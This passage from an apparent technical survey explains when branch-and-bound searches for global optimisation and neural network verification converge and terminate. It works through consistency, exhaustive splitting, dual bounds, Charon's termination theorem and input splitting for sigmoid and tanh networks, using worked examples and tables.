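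Conversely, a bound that sometimes worsens causes little trouble. The hidden split in the earlier example lowered the bound from −0.292 to −0.592, but −0.292 was still valid on the smaller part, so a search could keep it. The proof below assumes that the search always keeps the higher of the parent's bound and the new one, so βₖ never falls.

### Choosing the next part

A selection rule is bound-improving if, from any step, the search always splits a part whose bound equals the current βₖ within finitely many steps. Best-first search does this at every step. Always splitting the oldest remaining part is also bound-improving. Because βₖ never falls, a part with the lowest bound still has the lowest bound when the search splits it, and this happens after finitely many steps because only finitely many parts are older.

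Horst and Tuy's other condition is that the selection rule be complete, meaning that no part left unsplit forever contains a feasible point where f is below the limit of the values αₖ. The search can therefore leave a part unsplit forever if it contains no such point, even when its lower bound is poor.

A simple example shows how the two conditions differ. Let f(x) = x on [0, 1], and let the lower bound on an interval of width w with left end a be a − 2w. This bound converges to f as the interval shrinks. A search that always splits the leftmost part and evaluates f at midpoints finds the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which converge to the minimum, 0. Every neglected part lies to the right of 0, so the selection is complete. But the search never splits [1/2, 1], whose bound is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so βₖ never rises above −1/2 and the search never proves that its values are close to the minimum.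 Best-first search would eventually split [1/2, 1] and raise its bound.

### The convergence theorem

A search normally has some test for deleting parts without feasible points. The theorem also requires this deletion to be certain in the limit, which means that the limit set M̄ of every infinite nested sequence of parts contains a feasible point. This always holds when D is the whole box.

Suppose f is continuous, the subdivision is exhaustive, the lower bounds are strongly consistent, the selection rule is bound-improving, and deletion of empty parts is certain in the limit. If the search runs without a stopping rule, βₖ converges to the minimum v. If it also evaluates f at a feasible point of every part it splits, αₖ converges to v as well.

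The proof builds one nested sequence and compares its limit with v.

1. The sequence βₖ never falls and never exceeds v, so it has a limit β ≤ v. This step uses only the validity of the bounds and the rule that a part keeps its parent's bound if the new one is lower.
2. Because the selection rule is bound-improving, the search splits a part with the lowest current bound infinitely often. Call these splits "weakest-part splits". Infinitely many of them take place inside the initial box, so at least one of its two pieces also contains infinitely many. Move to that piece, and repeat the argument there. This gives a nested sequence M₁ ⊃ M₂ ⊃ … in which every M_q has infinitely many weakest-part splits among its descendants.
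3. Each M_q therefore has a descendant whose bound was equal to some βₖ. A part's bound is never above a descendant's bound, so β(M_q) ≤ βₖ ≤ β for every q.
4. Because the subdivision is exhaustive, the parts M_q shrink to a single point x̄.
5. Because deletion is certain in the limit, x̄ is feasible, so f(x̄) ≥ v.
6. Because the bounds are strongly consistent, β(M_q) converges to f(x̄). Together with step 3, this gives f(x̄) ≤ β.

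These steps give f(x̄) ≤ β ≤ v ≤ f(x̄), so all three are equal. The lower bounds βₖ therefore converge to the minimum, and x̄ is a minimiser. If the search evaluates f at a feasible point in each M_q, those points converge to x̄, and the values of f there converge to v by continuity. Since αₖ is at most the lowest of these values, it also converges to v.

Each time the search computes βₖ, the relaxation on the weakest part attains its minimum at some point. Wechsung and Barton adapt Horst's version of the theorem and also show that, under the same conditions, these points accumulate only at minimisers of f. They prove that the lower bounds converge even when f is discontinuous, provided that f attains its minimum and the bounds satisfy a form of strong consistency suited to jumps. Li and Grossmann apply the theorem to a method for planning problems with uncertain data. The method splits the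 part with the lowest bound by bisecting the variable with the largest scaled range. They prove convergence by verifying the theorem's four conditions in separate lemmas.

Horst and Tuy also give a version that assumes consistency directly. Then β(M_q) converges to α, the limit of the best known values. Step 3 gives β(M_q) ≤ β, so α ≤ β ≤ v ≤ α, and all three are again equal. This argument does not use the size of the parts, so exhaustiveness is one way to obtain consistency, not a separate requirement.

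With consistent bounds and complete selection, only the best known values are guaranteed to converge to v. The proof follows the parts that contain some minimiser x*. If the search never splits one of them, completeness gives v ≥ α. Otherwise these parts form an infinite nested sequence with β(M_q) ≤ f(x*) = v, and consistency gives α ≤ v. Wechsung and Barton extend this result to functions with jumps, as long as the value at a jump is never above the values approached nearby.

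### What goes wrong without each condition

Without strong consistency, the bound can fail to converge to the minimum, as with the reused line, where βₖ stays at −0.292 although the minimum is 0.05. The leftmost-first search is an example of what can go wrong without bound-improving selection.

To show why exhaustiveness matters, we add an unused input x₁ to the same network, so that f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2x₂) − tanh(x₂) + 0.05 on the square where both inputs range from 0 to 2. The verifier now recomputes the chord and tangent on every part, so its bounds converge whenever the parts shrink to a point. But if its rule cuts only x₁, every part keeps the full range [0, 2] for x₂ and has the same bound, −0.292. The search then keeps creating parts without deciding any of them. The proof fails at step 4 because the nested parts shrink to a segment instead of a point.

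Certain deletion matters only if some points of the box are infeasible. Suppose we minimise x on [0, 1] subject to 1/2 − x ≤ 0, so the minimum is 1/2. The search deletes a part if its lower bound on 1/2 − x is positive there, but this bound is always 0.6 too low. On [0, w], the computed bound is 1/2 − w − 0.6, which is negative, so the search can't delete the part. Best-first search then keeps splitting the interval next to 0, where the bound on the objective is 0, and βₖ never rises above 0. This happens even though the bounds on x are exact, because the parts shrink to the infeasible point 0.

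### Upper bounds and feasible points

The proof that αₖ converges requires feasible points near x̄. These are easy to find in verification because every point of the input box is feasible. The verifier can therefore evaluate the network at the midpoint of each part.

Schwarze, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *The improvement function in branch-and-bound methods for complete global optimization* that with nonconvex constraints, finding a feasible point can be as hard as solving the whole problem. Even if the lower bounds converge, the search may never find the usable upper bound needed to confirm that it has finished. A common workaround is to accept points that violate a constraint by less than a small tolerance, but Schwarze and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the resulting value can be arbitrarily far below the true minimum.

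For example, if we minimise x on [−1000, 1] subject to 10⁻⁹(1 − x) ≤ 0, only x = 1 is feasible, so the minimum is 1. If the search tolerates violations of up to 10⁻⁶, it accepts every x ≥ −999. It would then report −999 as an upper bound on the minimum and might delete the part of the domain that contains the true solution.

Schwarze and colleagues avoid the search for feasible points by moving the constraint into the objective. For a constraint ω(x) ≤ 0 and a candidate solution s, they consider

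ψ(x, s) = max{ω(x), f(x) − f(s)}

over the box. If ψ is negative at some x, that point satisfies the constraint strictly and has a lower objective value than s, so s is not a minimiser. If s is feasible and ψ is never negative, s survives the test. The surviving points are exactly the minimisers if at least one minimiser is a limit of points where ω is strictly negative. Without that condition, points with higher objective values may also survive. Appending the requirement to the network as extra layers has a similar effect in verification, since it moves a condition on the outputs into f and leaves only a box as the domain.

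If f has jumps, the upper bounds can fail to converge to the minimum even when the domain is a box. Wechsung and Barton give the example of a function on [1, 6] that equals 0 at x = 3 and is at least 1 everywhere else. The lower bounds can converge to 0, but a search that evaluates midpoints under repeated halving never reaches x = 3, so its best known value never falls below 1. Wechsung and Barton therefore assume that some minimiser is the tip of a cone-shaped region in which the values of f are close to the minimum. Sigmoid and tanh networks are continuous, so they do not need this assumption.

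### Deleting empty parts

Certain deletion is a requirement about the limit, so the test may miss empty parts many times. But in any infinite sequence of parts that shrinks to an infeasible point, it must detect at least one part as empty.

Convergent bounds on the constraints are enough to ensure that the search deletes parts shrinking to an infeasible point. Let D contain the points of the box where g(x) ≤ 0, with g continuous, and let the search delete a part if its lower bound on g is positive. If nested parts shrink to a point x̄ with g(x̄) > 0, their lower bounds on g converge to g(x̄), so one of the bounds must be positive. The search then deletes that part, which ends the sequence. Davarnia and colleagues prove a version of this result for their method, which represents constraints as layered graphs. If the boxes shrink to an infeasible point, the graph has no solutions from some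 box onwards. If they shrink to a feasible point, the relaxed solution set shrinks to that point.

Input splitting produces only non-empty boxes, so a verifier that uses it can skip the test for emptiness. The test matters again with hidden splitting, which can produce empty parts.

### Lagrangian dual bounds

A Lagrangian dual bound handles the objective and the constraints together. For constraints g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, g_r(x) ≤ 0, it assigns a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint, minimises f(x) + μ₁g₁(x) + … + μ_r g_r(x) over the part M, and chooses the multipliers that make this minimum as large as possible:

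d(M) = sup over μ ≥ 0 of min over x in M of [f(x) + Σ μᵢgᵢ(x)].

At a feasible point x, every term μᵢgᵢ(x) is zero or negative, so d(M) is at most f(x) for every feasible x in M. The multiplier for an equality constraint can have either sign.

In *Dual bounding procedures lead to convergent Branch–and–Bound algorithms*, Dür (2001) improved the convergence theory for these bounds and gave a condition for detecting infeasible parts from the dual's optimal value. For continuous functions and exhaustive subdivision, a short argument shows why this value can be used both to obtain convergent bounds and to detect infeasible parts.

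Suppose nested parts shrink to a feasible point x̄. Setting all multipliers to zero shows that d(M) is at least the minimum of f over M, which converges to f(x̄). Since x̄ is feasible and lies in every part, d(M) is also at most f(x̄). The dual bounds therefore converge to f(x̄), as strong consistency requires.

Suppose the parts shrink to an infeasible point, where some gᵢ is positive. By continuity, gᵢ is at least some c > 0 on all sufficiently small parts in the sequence. Raising μᵢ then raises the minimum by at least c for every unit of μᵢ, so d(M) is infinite. A solver can rule out feasible points in M as soon as the dual value at some finite μ exceeds the largest value of f on M, because d(M) would be at most f(x) if M contained a feasible x.

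The dual value can be finite on a part with no feasible points. For example, the constraints x = 1/2 and x(1 − x) ≤ 0.2 contradict each other, because x(1 − x) = 0.25 at x = 1/2. But on [0, 1], the endpoints average to 1/2, and x(1 − x) is zero at both. The dual counts this average as feasible, so its value stays finite. After a split at 1/2, neither half allows such an average, so the dual value is infinite on both.

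Kannan and Barton prove in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems* that dual bounds detect infeasible points at least as quickly as any convex relaxation, in which each function is replaced by a convex one that lies below it. One of their examples minimises x + y subject to −y² + y + 2 ≤ 0, with x fixed at 0 and y between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. The minimum is 2. Ignoring the constraint gives the lower bound 2 − ε, while the dual with multiplier 1/3 gives 2 − ε²/3. For ε = 0.3, these bounds are 1.7 and 1.97.

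Finding the best multipliers takes a lot of computation, so a solver may stop early. Kannan and Barton show that the error is still at most a constant times the width of the part if the functions have bounded slopes and the multipliers stay below a fixed limit. The solver must also set a multiplier to zero when interval bounds show that its constraint holds strictly on the whole part. Otherwise the term μᵢgᵢ(x) could lower the bound by an amount that does not vanish as the part shrinks. The remaining constraints have values near or above zero on a small part, so their terms can lower the bound only slightly. Early stopping also weakens the test for empty parts, because the dual value may still be too small to show that a part is empty. The result therefore also assumes a separate interval test for each constraint.

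### When the search ends

For verification, a guarantee that the search stops is more useful than the theorem's conclusion that the bounds converge. If the margin v is positive, the search stops after finitely many steps. Otherwise, its tree would contain an infinite nested sequence of undecided parts, all with bounds at or below zero. By exhaustiveness the parts shrink to a point x̄, and by strong consistency their bounds converge to f(x̄) ≥ v > 0. Some part in the sequence would then have a positive bound, so the verifier would have discarded it. This argument does not use the selection rule, so when the property holds strictly, the tree is finite in whatever order the verifier explores it, and depth-first search also finishes.

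The order does matter when the property is false. Take f(x) = (x − 1/3)²(0.9 − x) on [0, 1], which is zero at 1/3 and falls to −0.044 at x = 1. Suppose a search has exact lower bounds, evaluates f at midpoints and always explores the left piece first. Repeated halving never produces 1/3 as a midpoint, so the search keeps splitting the interval around 1/3 and never returns to [1/2, 1]. Best-first search splits the piece containing x = 1 each time and finds a negative value at 0.9375 after three splits.

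Bound-improving selection guarantees a counterexample whenever v is negative. The convergence theorem shows that αₖ converges to v, so αₖ becomes negative after finitely many steps.

The amount of work depends on the margin, which is m for f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + m on [0, 2]. The intervals [0, w] are the hardest to verify. The tangent at the midpoint w/2 crosses the vertical axis at about w³/12, so the lower bound on a small interval is about m − w³/12. The search must keep halving the left piece until w³/12 is below m, but it can discard each right piece immediately.

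| Margin m | Splits | Width of the last left part | Bounds computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.125 | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 0.0156 | 15 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 0.00195 | 21 |
| 0 | no limit | none | no limit |

The count grows slowly here because there is only one input and f rises steeply away from its minimum.

A tolerance ε > 0 removes the dependence on the margin. Suppose the verifier discards a part once its lower bound is above −ε. In an infinite sequence of undecided parts, the bounds would all be at most −ε, so f(x̄) ≤ −ε. But all the sampled values would be positive, so f(x̄) ≥ 0 by continuity. These inequalities contradict each other, so the search ends for every f and every selection rule. It either finds a point where f is at or below zero or proves that f is above −ε everywhere. If v lies between −ε and 0, either result is possible, and both are correct.

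Optimisation solvers use tolerances in a similar way. The generic algorithm that Kannan and Barton describe deletes every part whose lower bound is at least the best known value minus ε, and stops when no parts remain. The best known value is then at most ε above the minimum. Since the solver may compute its upper and lower bounds only approximately, the algorithm splits ε between the errors in the two bounds.

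### A minimum of exactly zero

The last row of the table is the earlier case f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), which meets every condition of the theorem. Halving the interval is exhaustive, the chord and tangent converge to the curves as the interval shrinks, best-first search is bound-improving, and no part is empty. The bounds are about −0.0099 on [0, 1/2], −0.0013 on [0, 1/4] and −0.00016 on [0, 1/8]. They converge to 0, as the theorem guarantees, but every one of them is negative, so the search never proves the true claim f(x) ≥ 0.

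Exact lower bounds would settle this claim at once, because the bound on [0, 2] would be 0. They do not always help with the strict claim f(x) > 0. Let f(x) = (x − 1/3)² on [0, 1]. The strict claim is false, but only at x = 1/3. The part containing 1/3 has an exact lower bound of 0, so the verifier can't discard it. But f is positive at every midpoint the verifier evaluates, so it never finds the counterexample. To end the search, it would have to evaluate f at exactly 1/3 or accept a tolerance, whatever bounds or selection rule it used.

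## Splitting the input box of a smooth network

A verifier that cuts only the input box of a sigmoid or tanh network can meet every condition of the convergence theorem. No part is empty, and halving the longest side is exhaustive because each cut multiplies the squared diameter of a box with n inputs by at most 1 − 3/(4n). The lower bounds converge to f as the boxes shrink because the activations have limited steepness. We write D for the diameter of a box, since δ will stand for a tolerance.

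### Error bounds through two layers

Take a network with two hidden layers,

f(x) = v·σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + c,

and a box whose side lengths form the vector s. Let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and let L be the steepest slope of σ, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The simplest way to bound f is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron separately. The width of a weighted sum is the sum of the widths times the absolute weights, and σ multiplies a width by at most L.

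| Quantity | Width of its interval |
|---|---|
| First-layer pre-activations | \|W₁\|s |
| First-layer outputs | at most L\|W₁\|s |
| Second-layer pre-activations | at most L\|W₂\|\|W₁\|s |
| Second-layer outputs | at most L²\|W₂\|\|W₁\|s |
| f | at most L²\|v\|\|W₂\|\|W₁\|s |

No side of the box is longer than D, so the last interval has width at most C·D, where C is L² times the sum of the entries of |v||W₂||W₁|. This interval contains every value of f on the box, so its lower end is at most C·D below the minimum of f there. If nested boxes shrink to a point x̄, the lower bounds therefore converge to f(x̄), as strong consistency requires. The same argument holds for deeper networks, with another factor of L|W| in the constant for each added layer.

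When the margin m is positive, the verifier can discard every box whose diameter is below m/C. If it always halves the longest side, each path through the tree has at most about (8n/3)·ln(C·D₀/m) cuts, where D₀ is the diameter of the whole input box.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, illustrates the error with a small steering network. Its inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is their difference, which must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the two neurons, so it gives [0, 22] for the output. The true range is [6, 16], because the output simplifies to x + 2y. Halving the range of y gives [2, 16] on one half and [6, 20] on the other, which proves the requirement.

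The paper also states a general rate. If the verifier cuts the input box X into N pieces per side, the overestimate is at most 2Lw(X)/N, where w(X) is the longest side of X and L is now a constant of the whole network. The printed formula combines only the N boxes along the diagonal of X, but the theorem behind it requires all Nⁿ boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) restates the theorem with all of them. The error falls in proportion to 1/N, but the number of boxes grows much faster than N.

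### The same argument for linear bounds

The chords and tangents of Zhang and colleagues also have an error of at most a constant times D. Each line meets the curve somewhere in the pre-activation interval, and the slopes of both lie between 0 and L, so on an interval of width r they differ by at most Lr.

The verifier now substitutes backwards through the two layers, using pre-activation intervals at least as tight as those in the table. Replacing the second-layer neurons with lines changes the value by at most L²|v||W₂||W₁|s. The coefficients on the first-layer outputs are then at most L|v||W₂| in size, so replacing the first-layer neurons adds at most the same amount of error. The resulting linear function is within 2C·D of f everywhere on the box, so its minimum is within 2C·D of the minimum of f. As with intervals, the verifier must recompute the bounds on each box, because a line kept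 from a larger box does not get tighter.

This estimate shows no advantage for linear bounds over intervals because it uses only the slope of σ. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in size, so a chord or tangent is within 0.385r² of the curve, and the error shrinks with the square of the diameter. In the worked example f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + m on [0, 2], the interval bound on [0, w] is m − tanh(w), so the search must halve the left piece until w is about m. Each right piece [w/2, w] has the bound m, so the search discards it immediately.

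| Margin m | Splits with intervals | Splits with chords and tangents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 31 | 10 |

The chords and tangents need about a third as many splits for small margins because their error near zero, where tanh is almost straight, shrinks with the cube of w.

### Charon's termination theorem

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) states a convergence result directly for networks. Its verifier, Charon, first uses gradient descent to search the current region for a point x* where f is at or below zero. If it finds none, it encloses the network's outputs with intervals or zonotopes (centrally symmetric polytopes) and checks whether the enclosure proves the property. If it doesn't, Charon cuts the region with a plane perpendicular to one input axis and calls itself on both pieces. A policy learned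 from earlier verification problems chooses the type of enclosure and the cut.

The theorem has two assumptions.

- **Assumption 1.** There is a fixed λ between 0 and 1 such that both pieces of every split have a diameter below λ times the diameter of the region that Charon split.
- **Assumption 2.** For each network there is a constant C such that the enclosure of the outputs on a region with diameter D has a diameter below C·D.

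Assumption 1 guarantees that subdivision is exhaustive and gives a rate at which the diameters shrink. In the paper's example, Charon halves one side of the square [0.3, 0.7]² and then cuts the other side of one half at 0.42. The diameters fall from 0.566 to 0.447 and then to at most 0.344, so both steps satisfy the assumption with λ = 0.8. Assumption 2 holds for interval arithmetic on sigmoid and tanh networks by the derivation above. Anderson and colleagues note that it also holds for zonotopes and for finite unions of intervals or zonotopes.

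Even with both assumptions, Charon might never stop, because gradient descent can miss the global minimum. Charon therefore tests for a counterexample with f(x*) ≤ δ instead of f(x*) ≤ 0, for some δ > 0 chosen in advance. With this change, it stops on every region of finite diameter.

The proof bounds the depth of the recursion. After k splits, a region has a diameter below λᵏD₀, so its enclosure has a diameter below CλᵏD₀. Suppose this is less than δ/2 and the test has not stopped the search. At x*, the score of the correct class then exceeds every other score by more than δ. Every point of the enclosure differs from the scores at x* by less than δ/2 in each score, so the correct class still leads everywhere in the enclosure. The enclosure proves the property, and Charon does not split the region again. The depth at which this must happen is

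k > log(2CD₀/δ) / log(1/λ).

For the unit square with C = 10, δ = 0.01 and cuts that halve the longest side (λ = 0.791), any path has at most 34 splits. The proof does not use the piecewise linearity of ReLU, so it also covers tanh and sigmoid networks, although all 602 problems in the paper's experiments use ReLU networks.

By the limit argument from the previous section, the regions on an endless path could only shrink to a point where f is exactly zero. The changed test therefore matters only if f has such a point. If the margin is positive, f has none, so Charon also stops with the original test.

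Charon's tolerance also changes which answers can be wrong. Its proofs are exact but its counterexamples may not be real, whereas a search that discards parts with a lower bound above −ε returns only real counterexamples but its proofs hold only up to ε. If Charon does not verify the property, it returns a point where the score of the correct class exceeds some other score by at most δ, a guarantee called δ-completeness. The tolerance measures a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs, so there may be no real counterexample near that point or anywhere else. In the worked example with margin 0.05, Charon could report x = 0 as a counterexample with a tolerance of 0.1, although the property holds, but would have to find a proof with a tolerance of 0.01.

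### Is Assumption 1 easy to enforce?

Anderson and colleagues remark that any splitting policy can easily satisfy Assumption 1 if it places the cut away from the boundary of the region. This is not sufficient, because the direction of the cut matters too. Take a rectangle with sides 1 and d, where d is small, and halve the short side. The ratio of the new diameter to the old one is

√((1 + d²/4)/(1 + d²)).

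The ratio is 0.791 for a square, 0.996 for d = 0.1 and 0.99996 for d = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as d goes to 0. Each cut is as far from the boundary as possible, but no fixed λ below 1 bounds the ratio for all of them. The earlier example of a non-exhaustive rule, which keeps halving the same side of a square, produces rectangles of this kind.

The position of the cut also needs a stronger condition. Charon can place the plane anywhere from the centre of the region to x*, and shifts it slightly if it would lie on the boundary. But x* may lie very close to the boundary without touching it, so the cuts can still remove ever thinner slivers. A fixed minimum fraction again prevents this. If the plane moves at most 90% of the way from the centre to x*, each piece keeps at least 5% of the region's width along the dimension being split.

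With this limit, always cutting the longest side satisfies Assumption 1 for networks with a given number of inputs, n. As printed, the assumption requires a single λ for all networks, and even exact halving doesn't meet this requirement because its λ approaches 1 as n grows. However, the termination proof applies to one network at a time, so λ may depend on n.

The proof also works if the policy cuts the longest side at least once in every j consecutive splits along each path, because no cut makes a region larger. The policy can choose the other cuts freely, and they need not shrink the diameter by a fixed factor. This relaxation multiplies the depth limit by at most about j.

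### Cutting the most influential input

Charon's policy splits the box along either its longest side or the side with the greatest influence on the score of the correct class. Its definition of influence comes from ReluVal, which in essence uses rule C of Csendes and Ratz and multiplies the length of the side by an upper bound on the gradient. Anderson and colleagues do not examine whether splitting by influence satisfies Assumption 1, so the analysis below is ours.

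The factor for length helps, because a side loses influence each time the verifier halves it. Suppose the gradient bounds for all inputs stay between two positive numbers g and G. The verifier then cuts a side only if it is at least g/G times as long as the longest one. If the cut is at the midpoint, the squared diameter falls by a factor of at most

1 − 3g²/(4nG²),

so Assumption 1 holds. The factor can be very close to 1. For two inputs with g = 1 and G = 100 it is 0.99996, although the actual search may shrink the boxes much faster than this worst case.

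If the gradient bound for some input is zero, the rule may never cut that input. This can happen even when the input matters, because Charon measures influence on the correct class alone, while f also depends on the other classes. Let both inputs range over [0, 2], let the correct class have the score tanh(x₁), and let its only competitor have the score tanh(x₂) − tanh(2x₂) − 0.05. Then

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(x₁) + tanh(2x₂) − tanh(x₂) + 0.05,

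which has the margin 0.05. The second input has no influence on tanh(x₁), so the rule always cuts the first. On every box that contains x₁ = 0, the interval bound stays at −0.914, and with δ below 0.05 the test for counterexamples never stops the search either. This is a stall.

Charon avoids stalling if its policy selects the longest side often enough, but the published design does not guarantee that it will. The policy uses only four features: the distance from the centre of the region to x*, the value of f at x*, the size of the gradient there and the average side length. If gradient descent finds the minimum at (0, 0) each time, all four converge to fixed values along the stalled sequence. A policy that favours the influential input at those values will therefore keep selecting it. Requiring a cut of the longest side at regular intervals would prevent the stall.

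### Completeness when the answer is a probability

Boetius and colleagues use input splitting to bound the probability that a network meets a requirement when its inputs follow a known distribution. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes on which their algorithm has proved the requirement. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes on which the requirement certainly fails. Boxes that cross the boundary between success and failure may never be decided, so the algorithm relies on their total probability going to zero.

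The authors prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under four conditions:

- the bounds on the network's output close up as a box shrinks to a point;
- the splitting rule keeps narrowing every input;
- the search eventually selects every box of positive probability;
- the requirement function g is exactly zero only with probability zero.

To decide a statement about these probabilities, such as a fairness ratio of at least 0.8, the algorithm also requires that the statement not hold with exact equality. Exact equality is the probabilistic counterpart of the zero-margin case.

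The condition on g is easier to meet for smooth networks than for ReLU networks. A ReLU network can be constant, and therefore zero, on a whole region. A function built only from weighted sums and sigmoid or tanh neurons is analytic, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero. If the inputs have a probability density, that set has probability zero.

The proof uses the property that all undecided boxes shrink to points, but the printed condition on splitting is too weak to guarantee this. It requires only that, for each box and each input, some later box inside it is narrower in that input. A rule that cuts x₁ in every lower piece and x₂ in every upper piece satisfies this, yet the boxes reached by always taking the lower piece are never cut in x₂ again. That path does no harm here because it has probability zero. But a rule that cuts x₂ in ever rarer descendants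 can also satisfy the condition and still leave almost every point in boxes that stop narrowing in x₂. Halving the longest side guarantees the property for a bounded box of continuous inputs.

Boetius and colleagues get their best running times from a different rule, BaBSB, which tries a cut along each input, estimates the resulting bounds with interval arithmetic and keeps the most promising cut. They say that their completeness theorem does not cover this rule, yet all the main experiments use it. They also propose a hybrid that cuts the longest side at every k-th level of the tree and uses BaBSB elsewhere. The hybrid runs about as fast as BaBSB, and its regular longest-side cuts shrink every box to a point, just as they would repair Charon.

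Their convergence proof for linear bounds covers only fully connected ReLU networks, but they remark that similar arguments work for other activations. The two-layer derivation above is such an argument for sigmoid and tanh, provided the pre-activation intervals shrink with the box.

In practice, the bounds can narrow slowly even with few inputs. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, after an hour the algorithm had narrowed the probability of a violation to between 1.12% and 1.75%. On a benchmark of income predictions, it solved each problem with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but did not finish the eight-input problem within the one-hour limit.

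### Faster bounds and the number of inputs

Input splitting analyses the same network on many boxes, so a verifier can save time by preparing part of the computation once. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* with Scepter, which compiles the bounding procedure for a fixed network architecture and reuses the compiled program on every box. They tested the same splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds, a form of linear bounds, computed by either Scepter or the established library auto_LiRPA. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, the procedure proved 68 properties with Scepter that it could not prove with auto_LiRPA.

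Scepter computes the same bounds as the general procedure, apart from rounding, so it reduces the time per box but doesn't change the rate of convergence. It was on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA across the networks that both programs could handle. If every box has to be split, processing 5.69 times as many boxes adds only about two and a half levels to the tree.

Halving a box's diameter can take one cut per input, so halving the error bound everywhere can turn one box into 2ⁿ boxes, where n is the number of inputs. That is 32 boxes for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for a greyscale image of 784 pixels. The convergence theorem still holds for the image, but a search that has to go that deep will never finish. Ugare and colleagues accordingly use input splitting for collision-avoidance networks and ReLU splitting for image classifiers.

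## Convergence without shrinking every part to a point

The proof of the convergence theorem uses exhaustive subdivision for only one purpose, which is to make the error of the relaxation vanish. A search can achieve this in other ways, even if its parts stay large. Let ω_q be the point where the relaxation on the part M_q attains its minimum, so that β(M_q) is the relaxed value there. Suppose that ω_q is always feasible and that

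f(ω_q) − β(M_q) → 0

along every infinite nested sequence of parts. We call this difference the gap at ω. If the search evaluates f at each ω_q, the best known value α is at most f(ω_q), so α − β(M_q) also goes to zero. This is Horst and Tuy's consistency condition, and it does not mention the diameter of the parts.

For verification with a positive margin v, f(ω_q) is at least v, so the lower bound is positive once the gap is smaller than v. The gap only has to go to zero along a subsequence, because α never rises and the bounds along a nested sequence never fall.

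### Leaving some variables unsplit

Falk and Soland (1969), in *An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems*, minimise a sum φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ) of one-variable terms, with x in a closed set G and each variable in a given range. The lower bound on each part comes from replacing the objective with its convex support, the highest convex function that lies below it, as Graves and Whinston describe in *Nonconvex programming*. For a separable function on a box, the convex support is the sum of the convex envelopes of the individual terms.

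In a separable problem, a variable xᵢ can stay unsplit if its own term φᵢ is convex, because a convex φᵢ is its own envelope and contributes no error however wide the range of xᵢ is. For −x₁² + x₂⁴ + 3x₃, the search therefore needs to split only x₁. A sequel, *An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems II*, extends the method to constraints that are sums of nonconvex terms. The solution of the relaxation may then violate the true constraints, so the error in the constraints must also vanish at ω.

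A variable can sometimes stay unsplit even if it appears in a nonconvex term. The product xy is not convex, but it becomes linear in x once y is fixed. On a rectangle with sides w_x and w_y, the convex envelope of xy is at most w_x·w_y/4 below it. For y·(c₁x₁ + … + c₁₀₀x₁₀₀), relaxing each product separately gives an error of at most

(w_y/4)·(|c₁|w₁ + … + |c₁₀₀|w₁₀₀),

where wᵢ is the width of the range of xᵢ. Halving the range of y halves this limit, so a search can make the error as small as it likes by splitting one variable out of 101. This would not work for −x². Its error reaches w_x²/4 in the middle of the range of x, whatever happens to the other variables.

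The general condition is that the relaxation's largest error on a part goes to zero whenever the ranges of the split variables shrink to zero width, while all other variables keep their full ranges. The lower bounds then converge to the minimum of f over the limit set of the parts. Strong consistency requires exactly this convergence when the limit set contains more than one point. Kearfott, Castille and Tyagi, in *A General Framework for Convexity Analysis*, credit Epperly and Pistikopoulos with investigating branching on a subset of the variables, called reduced-space branch-and-bound, in 1997.

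The saving can be large when most variables enter linearly. In *A generalization of ω-subdivision ensuring convergence of the simplicial algorithm*, Kuno and Ishihama (2015) tested a search on objectives that are quadratic in some variables and linear in the rest, and split only the space of the quadratic variables. Their largest problems had 250 variables, of which 75 to 125 were quadratic.

Leaving variables unsplit changes where the search should look for counterexamples. For f(x, y) = x + 3/2 − y² with both inputs between −1 and 1, only y needs splitting, and there is a counterexample at x = −1, y = 1, where f is −1/2. If the search evaluates f at the midpoint of each part, x is always 0, so it never finds a value below 1/2. Evaluating f at ω finds the counterexample at once. With exhaustive subdivision, the search could evaluate f at any point of each part and would eventually find a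 counterexample.

### Splitting the values of linear functions

A search can also split the range of a quantity computed from the variables. Let a be the average of x₁, …, x₅₀ and b the average of x₅₁, …, x₁₀₀, with every input between 0 and 1, and minimise the product of

p(x) = 1 + a and q(x) = 2 − a + b.

The minimum of pq is 2, attained when b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Interval arithmetic gives p in [1, 2] and q in [1, 3], so it proves only that pq ≥ 1.

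McCormick (1985), in *Global Solutions to Factorable Nonlinear Optimization Problems Using Separable Programming Techniques*, rewrites any product as a difference of two squares. With p = z₁ + z₂ and q = z₁ − z₂, we get

pq = z₁² − z₂², where z₁ = (3 + b)/2 and z₂ = (2a − 1 − b)/2.

Only −z₂² is nonconvex, so we replace it with its chord over the range of z₂, which is [−1, 1/2]. This leaves a convex problem in the 100 inputs, which a solver can minimise directly. Its solution has all inputs equal to 0, where z₂ = −1/2, so we split the range of z₂ at that value.

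| Range of z₂ | Lower bound on pq |
|---|---|
| [−1, 1/2] | 1.5 |
| [−1, −1/2] | 2 |
| [−1/2, 1/2] | 2 |

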